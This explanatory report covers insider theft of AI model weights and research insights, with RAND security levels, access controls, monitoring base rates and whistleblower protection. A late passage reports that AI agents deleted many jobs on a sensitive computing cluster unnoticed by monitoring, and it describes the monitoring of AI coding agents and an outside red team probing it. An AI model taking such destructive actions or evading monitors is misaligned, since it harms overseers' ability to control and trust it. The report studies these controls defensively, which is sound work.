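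In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers. Meta approved them case by case, according to CyberScoop. The next month someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Someone also asked Meta, on the company's own page for the code, to add a link to the leaked files. The leak presumably began with an approved researcher, or with someone who got the files from one. Members of the U.S. Senate (2023) later wrote to Meta about the risks, pointing out that it had let researchers download the model, while other developers kept theirs under central control.

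The Mistral model appeared online in January 2024 under the name "Miqu", and some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described the model as an old one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy but doesn't prevent its use.

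Size did little to prevent either leak. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, far less than the 2-terabyte model in the examples above. More importantly, the people who received these models were supposed to have the whole file. As in Manning's case, the owner had given many people copies or access and needed all of them to keep the secret.

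The Mistral leaker worked for another company but was an insider with respect to the file, by Bishop and Gates's definition. Neither leak shows that an employee of an AI developer can get weights past the developer's own defences.

In the best-known incidents of 2026, neither Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, nor the contractors who misused Anthropic's models are known to have taken any weights.

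### Know-how is much easier to carry

Alfozan's alleged recorder could have captured people explaining how to build a model, though not the model's weights. According to Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to hide more devices around the building. Conversations about how to build a model can contain algorithmic insights, and stealing those is much more comparable to what Manning, Snowden and Ding did than stealing weights is.

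RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, covers techniques for training models, improving them after the main training, and running them efficiently. It excludes weights, raw data and anything already public. These techniques are valuable because they save computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A company a year ahead in technique could therefore match a rival with almost three times its computing power.

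Some of the most important insights are very short. Participants in the study thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Others are longer, such as a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but their size gives them no real protection. 50,000 lines of 50 characters come to only 2.5 megabytes. The slow connection that needs 23 days to transfer the weights would transfer that much in under three seconds.

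Insights are also harder to keep in one place. A company can keep weights on its servers alone, but a training method may exist in code, slides, chat messages and the memories of the people who developed it. Researchers have to understand the method to improve it, so limiting them to a permitted interface does little to protect it.

The study lists 44 ways to steal insights, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The other six are:

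- exploiting what former employees know
- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets

Five of the six methods work by seeing, hearing or talking to people, and most of those take little technical skill. They would be of limited use for stealing weights, because an overheard password is at best one step in a longer theft. They are better suited to stealing insights, since overhearing one can be enough to steal it.

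Some insights are worth more than the weights of any single model, because a company can use them in every model it builds afterwards. The study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival who stole it before publication could have improved each of its own models, but would still have needed data, engineers and a great deal of computing power. Stolen weights are more useful to a thief without those resources, because they provide a working model.

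### What RAND says about insiders and insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match RAND's categories of attacker as SL1 to SL5 do. The main idea is to divide the insights into compartments so that few people know all of them.

| Level | How the company divides its insights |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | It relies on basic security, with little or no division |
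| ISL2 | Staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it, as an informal practice |
| ISL3 | Each formal compartment has a list of the people allowed in |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the work stays in isolated buildings |

As with weights, ISL3 is the first level that should stop insiders. The study says that a single knowledgeable employee can be a "complete vector for insight theft", so the theft may require no accomplice and no other method. At ISL4 the compartments should limit even an employee planted by a foreign state to one area of research, although the study acknowledges that detecting such a person would remain difficult.

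Many leaks would involve no thief inside the company. The experts worried about employees who give away too much at conferences and parties, sometimes to a stranger who has planned the conversation. Unlike Manning, Snowden and Ding, these employees have no bad intentions, and they may not realise that what they said was secret.

All of this is based on expert opinion rather than a count of real leaks. Of the 20 experts, three specialised in obtaining secrets through people and only one in AI research. They rated each method as feasible or not, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale. The experts' agreement that people are the main risk is still fairly persuasive, because insights so clearly depend on people, but the study is weaker evidence of how often insights leak.

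The list of 44 methods also fits outside attackers better than employees who act alone. The study says it treats insider threats as a separate category of attack, but none of its nine categories has that name. Bribery, extortion and planted candidates all involve an outside organisation. The passage that comes closest to describing someone like Manning is about adversaries who cooperate with disgruntled or ideological employees. The entry on hidden microphones assumes that the attacker has to get into the building, but Alfozan already worked there.

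To illustrate the risk from former employees, the study cites a 2025 indictment whose details match Ding's. He is an odd example, because he uploaded the documents while he still worked at Google. His remark to Yuan Ye that knowledge stops being confidential once a person leaves illustrates the risk better. If Ding had relied on his memory, he would have taken far less detail to Zhisuan, but Google would have had no uploads to find.

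## Which controls limit an insider, and what do they cost?

An employer can limit insiders by reducing what each person can reach or take away, or by making it more likely that somebody notices a theft. Manning, Snowden and Ding all worked under some controls of both kinds, but those controls did not cover the methods they used.

The table gives estimates of what each control would have done in the three cases if the employer had applied it properly. These estimates cannot be tested, and a person who met one obstacle might have found a way round it.

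| Control | Manning | Snowden | Ding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Would probably have kept most of the cables from her | Might have reduced what he took | Might have reduced what he took |
| Permitted interface | Would probably have stopped the bulk download of cables | Might have slowed him | Little effect |
| Multiparty authorisation | Might have stopped her | Would probably have stopped him removing files alone | Little effect |
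| Limit on output rate | Would probably have stopped the bulk download of cables | Little effect | Little effect |
| Control of removable media | Would probably have stopped most of it | Little effect | No effect |
| Data loss prevention | Might have raised an alarm | Little effect | Would probably have stopped him if it had blocked personal accounts |
| Vetting and monitoring | Monitoring might have caught the download | Monitoring might have caught him searching colleagues' drives | Monitoring might have caught the first uploads |

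### Least privilege

Under least privilege, an employer gives each employee access only to what the job requires. Manning's superiors wanted analysts to use the diplomatic cables, but a stricter system could have limited her to those about Iraq. It could not have kept the Iraq war reports from her, because she used them every day. Ding wrote software for GPUs, so Google might have kept its TPU documents from him. Snowden is a harder case because an administrator's job requires wide access.

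The weak point is deciding what a job requires. At SL1, RAND expects only a few broad roles, such as engineering and human resources. With such broad roles, Ding could have read anything open to engineers. At SL2, the security team regularly removes permissions people no longer need, but the whole relevant development team may still have access to the weights.

SL3 is much stricter. No employee keeps permanent access, and no outside service has any. RAND also suggests a limit for each kind of access:

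- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out
- 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network
- 20 people may make copies

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company aggressively cuts the number of people with access, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

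Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal the weights each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is 63% with 1,000 people, 9.5% with 100, and 3% with 30. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 provides most of the benefit. Cutting it from 100 to 30 probably disrupts more work per person removed, because the people who still have access have the best reasons for it.

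The number of people with access also matters less if most of them cannot copy the weights. RAND thinks restricted interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity, and its benchmark limits only the number of people who can make copies, to the low tens.

### Permitted interfaces

For SL3, RAND describes three designs for permitted interfaces, which let staff use the weights without copying them. A company can use different designs for different teams.

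In the most restrictive design, the security team approves a few programs that are hard to abuse. One program might take in text and return text. Another, for researchers training the model further, would pass numbers through the model in both directions without revealing the weights. A second design lets researchers run any code they like on a secure machine that releases very little data. The most flexible design is an isolated room where engineers can work freely but nobody may bring in or take out an electronic device.

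These interfaces can leak in ways that are easy to miss. For example, RAND points out that an engineer could extract every weight by repeatedly running a program that returns one weight on request. The isolated room's security depends on finding every hidden device, which will get harder as devices shrink.

These controls mainly burden researchers. RAND acknowledges that much existing software, including popular tools for debugging and for studying how models work internally, needs full access to the weights and fits none of the three designs. A company would have to rebuild those tools or have the people who use them work in the isolated room.

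A database that displayed cables one at a time and blocked direct requests from programs like Wget would probably have kept Manning from taking 250,000 of them. The same control would not have stopped Ding, because engineers need to read documents.

### Limits on output rate

An output rate limit caps how fast data can leave a secure system. RAND suggests that the machines on which researchers run their own code should release less than 1% of the size of the weights each year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is less than 20 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take more than a century.

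It also suggests a much looser monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each of up to 50 researchers. One researcher would need about 167 years to remove the 2-terabyte model, but a thief who could use all 50 quotas would need only 40 months.

Compression shortens these times. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, partly because a thief could store each weight less precisely. At a tenth of the size, one researcher would need almost 17 years, and a theft using 50 quotas would take four months. That is still slow enough to discourage a lone employee.

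The experts also had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

Both sides may be right, but about different kinds of machine. At SL4, RAND extends the limit to every connection and suggests 5% of the weights' size a year, which is 100 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model. If each user receives 240,000 bits of text a day, the figure Brown and colleagues used, a secure site with a million users would send out 30 gigabytes a day and use up its annual allowance in just over three days. To stay within the limit all year, it could serve only about 9,000 users. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and for public services it would have to be far higher. A strict limit suits research machines much better, because a researcher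 can often manage with a small file of results.

At SL4, RAND also wants the hardware to enforce the limit, for example through cables that cannot carry more data, so an administrator could not raise it in software.

A cap of 200 cables a day would have stretched Manning's 13-day download to almost three and a half years. Snowden would probably have been exempt, because his job required moving large numbers of files. Ding took only 1,255 documents in a year, so any cap low enough to stop him would have made it hard for other engineers to work.

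### Multiparty authorisation

If a sensitive action needs two people's approval, a thief has to deceive or recruit a colleague. At SL3, RAND expects at least two people to approve every change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new copy of the full weights. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that someone who has taken over two employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

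The rule is useless if people can bypass it. RAND warns about software that lets a user force a change through, and about files that people can open without the approved tools.

Colleagues may also approve requests out of habit or kindness. According to the NSA's memo, one of Snowden's colleagues typed a password into Snowden's computer at his request. An intern scanned Ding's badge while Ding was in China. Colleagues who do such favors would probably also approve a request that looked routine.

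A two-person rule might have stopped Manning from taking her discs, but only if the second person had checked what was on them, since making backups was normal in her unit. The rule would have been a bigger obstacle to Snowden, who removed files alone and after hours. It would have done little to stop Ding, because no company can require a second person's approval whenever an engineer takes notes.

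### Control of removable media

Someone who cannot write to a disc or memory stick has to find another way to move a large file. At SL3, RAND recommends that companies disable USB ports for devices they have not approved. At SL4, it recommends that they remove the USB ports from machines that hold weights, or fill the ports with epoxy, and ban phones and memory sticks near those machines.

This would probably have stopped most of Manning's leak, because she had no other practical way to get hundreds of thousands of records off a network that was not connected to the internet. It would not have affected Ding, who used the internet.

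The usual weakness of these controls is their exemptions. In March 2011, Takai and Ferguson testified that the Pentagon had disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12% of the machines on its secret network. Exemptions exist because some people need to move data. Snowden was one of them, so the NSA's ban on copying files to memory sticks did not stop him.

### Data loss prevention

Data loss prevention software looks for signs that a file is sensitive, such as a label, a phrase or the folder it came from, and then alerts someone or blocks the transfer. It works well against careless employees, who do not disguise what they send. A person can defeat it by changing the file, as Ding did, perhaps unintentionally, when he pasted Google's text into his own notes.

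Blocking all uploads to personal accounts might have worked better, because Google would not have needed to recognise the documents. But Ding's personal account was on Google's own storage service, which its staff presumably also used for work, so the software would have had to tell personal accounts from work accounts.

Model weights are easier to recognise because of their size, although a thief can encrypt them and send them in small pieces. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has permission to use, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alarm, but it notes that many experts consider such traps ineffective. These traps seem particularly unlikely to catch an engineer who already knows where the real weights are.

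### Vetting

Vetting is meant to keep dangerous people out, or away from the most sensitive systems. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems.

Background checks work best against someone with a false identity or a hidden past, and much less well against someone who changes after being hired. Manning and Snovden both held security clearances, and Robert Hanssen began spying three years after his background investigation. Background checks alone would probably not have stopped any of the three main thefts.

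Repeated screening addresses part of this problem, and colleagues can help by reporting worrying behaviour. RAND cites a Defense Department report that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of exfiltration, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but the figure covers only convicted employees, so it does not show how many innocent employees behave the same way.

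Vetting also has to cover executives. Eric O'Neill, who used to work in counterintelligence at the FBI, told Fortune that staff need a way to intervene when an executive will not listen (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*).

### Why most alarms are false

Monitoring software looks for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden increase in downloads. Even if the software is accurate, most of the people it flags will be innocent, because thieves are so rare.

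Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, one of whom is a thief. Its software has a 95% chance of flagging the thief and a 1% chance of flagging each innocent person. It will flag about 20 of the 1,999 innocent employees, since 1,999 × 0.01 = 19.99. The expected number of correct flags is 0.95, so the share of flags that are right is

0.95 / (0.95 + 19.99) ≈ 4.5%

A company can improve this by making the software more accurate or by watching fewer people.

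| Staff monitored | False alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | About 20 | 4.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | About 2 | 32% |
| 100, including the thief | 1% | About 1 | 49% |

The last row is another argument for least privilege. If only 100 people can reach the weights, the company can concentrate its monitoring on them, and about half of its flags will be correct.

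Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the software ran every week and its errors were independent, it would flag about 41% of innocent employees, or more than 800 people, at least once in a year. In practice the errors would not be independent. The software would probably flag the same administrators repeatedly, because their work involves moving large files.

A flag therefore justifies checking a log, but it is far too weak to justify an accusation. Checking 20 people is manageable, and far better than checking 2,000, but the checks have to be thorough. A fellow administrator asked Snowden why his drive was so full and accepted a plausible answer, and Google closed its first inquiry into Ding without finding the 14,000 pages.

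Anthropic uses a similar system to watch its AI coding agents for harmful actions, not its employees for theft. According to its risk report of February 2026, the system produced about 10,000 positives a week. Another model filtered out common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Neither the system nor the staff found any action that would have contributed significantly to the dangers the company was looking for.

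### The US reforms after Manning and Snowden

In October 2011 President Obama responded to Manning's leak with Executive Order 13587. It required every agency that used classified networks to set up a programme for detecting insider threats and to appoint a senior official to protect the networks. It also created a National Insider Threat Task Force, which published minimum standards in November 2012.

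Snowden had made his first mass download that July, nine months after the order and four months before the standards. The reforms were still not fully in place at his workplace when he left. In October 2013, officials told Reuters that the NSA had failed to install its newest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site because the site lacked the bandwidth to run it.

Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, announced the two-person rule for administrators in June 2013, soon after the first Snowden stories appeared. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general examined several of the NSA's new measures and found that the agency had introduced some of them but had not consistently locked its server racks. It had also fallen short of its plans to reduce the number of people with privileged access and to monitor what they did. The House Intelligence Committee concluded the same year that the NSA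 and the other intelligence agencies had not done enough to prevent another massive leak.

Harold Martin's case suggests the committee was right. Martin, an NSA contractor, took classified material home for about two decades, until the FBI arrested him in August 2016, more than three years after Snowden left Hawaii. Joshua Schulte copied the CIA's hacking tools in 2016, and Jack Teixeira began leaking in 2022.

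The 2011 order did not prevent the later leaks. It may have prevented others, but thefts that employees abandoned cannot be counted. The record is better evidence that large organisations take years to carry out such reforms than that the controls do not work.

### What AI companies say they do

AI companies have hired quickly for this work. Ma cites figures from the data firm Revelio Labs, which Reuters compiled.

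| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2025 | Hires in 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The figures show that the companies are spending more on the problem, but not whether their secrets are harder to steal.

Companies have also restricted access to their offices and hired from intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve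 watching its own staff. Its advertisement for an *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* asks for experience of both human and technical investigations.

Constantin also quotes the filing that Anthropic made before its shares went on sale in November 2026. The company said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure people after they join. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but the report of false identities is stronger evidence than a press statement because it describes something that had already happened, and misleading investors can bring legal penalties.

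Anthropic's February report lists ten controls on its model weights. Several, such as hardware login keys and hourly re-authentication, mainly stop an outsider who has stolen an employee's password. An employee can meet those requirements legitimately. The controls most relevant to insiders are limits on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to weights, a ban on saving weights to outside storage, and central monitoring. Another control allows only approved software on staff computers. It would have blocked the copy of Wget that Manning brought in, but not the copy the NSA had already installed for Snowden.

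The same report still excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines by their access, as the 2025 policy did. Anthropic says stopping such people would take more investment in security than it has made so far. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company's next report kept the exclusion and added that no leading AI developer currently meets that standard. Anthropic also withheld caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version.

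### What anyone has tested

Anthropic describes its ten controls but gives no test results for them. It does give results for the system that monitors its AI agents, which caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks and 98% to 100% of the examples in two smaller sets. These results are encouraging, but they come from an early pilot and concern AI systems, not staff.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a staff member of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, only some of which the company has since fixed. In a separate incident, AI agents working for an employee deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. The monitoring did not cover that employee's use of AI, and Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone.

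An alleged bugging at OpenAI's offices may have accidentally tested the company's security controls. *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* (Wilkins) describes fingerprint readers, limits on who could discuss sensitive projects, and computers that needed approval to connect to the internet. If the allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan are true, he still hid a recorder in a room he had no permission to use, and OpenAI found it only afterwards. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) saw the case as a reason to limit employees' access more tightly.

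At SL3, RAND recommends that the company test its security more directly by giving a skilled outside team an employee's login, the system's design and a large budget, then asking the team to steal the weights. A published result would be far more informative than a list of controls or a count of former spies.

### The cost to productivity and trust

RAND expects a company at SL3 to have a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of its staff, whichever is larger, which would be 100 people at a company of 2,000. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they happen, which RAND acknowledges may cause significant delays. Its experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of the costs and benefits varied widely.

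Dividing research into compartments also keeps teams from developing ideas together, and nobody can count the ideas lost this way. The US government had a serious reason to share more intelligence after the attacks of September 2001, although the sharing later helped Manning and Snowden. An AI company that overreacts to Ding's case could share too little among its own teams.

Competition also discourages a company from adopting these controls alone. In a later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways to improve security across the industry. They expect government-enforced standards to bring the most security and the heaviest burden, and self-regulation to bring the least of both. Common rules would at least keep a careful company from falling behind a careless one. A more modest proposal in the study is to give AI developers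 wider access to the government's vetting programmes.

Security also depends partly on trust. RAND's recommendations rely on employees to report lost devices, suspicious approaches and colleagues who worry them, and at SL2 RAND wants the reporting of a lost device to be "blameless". But at SL3 it suggests that companies might warn staff of aggressive prosecution for tampering with sensitive files, even through negligence. An engineer who accidentally mishandles a sensitive file might then not report it. Companies would do better to reserve that threat for deliberate theft.

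### Suspicion by nationality

Alfozan is a Saudi national, and his arrest started an argument about whether AI companies should employ so many foreigners. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, report that some technology leaders consider the industry's reliance on foreign talent a national security risk, while others want to recruit more foreign workers. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, called in April 2026 for a faster route to citizenship for these workers. President Trump awarded national medals to six technology leaders that October, and five of them were immigrants.

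Nationality is a very poor way to find a thief. The argument for extra scrutiny of foreign employees is that some governments pressure their citizens abroad, for instance by threatening relatives at home, and that risk is real. But even if foreign employees were five times as likely as others to steal secrets, at 1 in 2,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000, 99.95% of them would be innocent in any given year.

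A company that concentrated on foreigners would also have overlooked Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira, who are all American. Its foreign staff might become less willing to report an approach from their own government, the kind of report the company most needs. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, after critics said it cast suspicion on people of Chinese descent. The department denied any bias but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

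Limits on access avoid most of this problem because they apply to everyone with the same job. Verifying applicants' identities also avoids most of it, and is the right response to the false identities in Anthropic's filing. A company can also offer help to any employee who comes under pressure, whatever its source.

### A safe way to raise the alarm

Controls on copying apply equally to spies and whistleblowers. Software that could catch Manning or Snowden would have caught them regardless of their motives, and an AI company could use the same software to find out who told a regulator about a dangerous model.

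Employees therefore need a protected channel for their concerns. The 2011 order barred the use of its programmes to deter disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Of the three compliance schemes that Mitch and colleagues outline for AI security, only the government-enforced one lists whistleblower reporting and protections.

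One objection is that such channels would not have prevented the famous leaks. Ding wanted to start a company, so a channel would have been irrelevant to him. Manning wanted a public debate, which an inspector general could not have given her. Snowden had an official channel but said the law would not have protected him if he had used it. His case supports stronger protection, though nobody can know whether he would have relied on it.

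Another objection is that a thief could pose as a whistleblower. This is a smaller problem for weights than for documents. A whistleblower can use a document to prove that a company lied about a danger, but rarely needs a copy of the weights, and releasing one could cause the harm that the whistleblower fears. A company can therefore control the copying of weights very strictly without hindering whistleblowing much. It should be more careful about restricting documents, because the compartments that protect its research methods can also hide evidence of wrongdoing from the employees most likely to report it.
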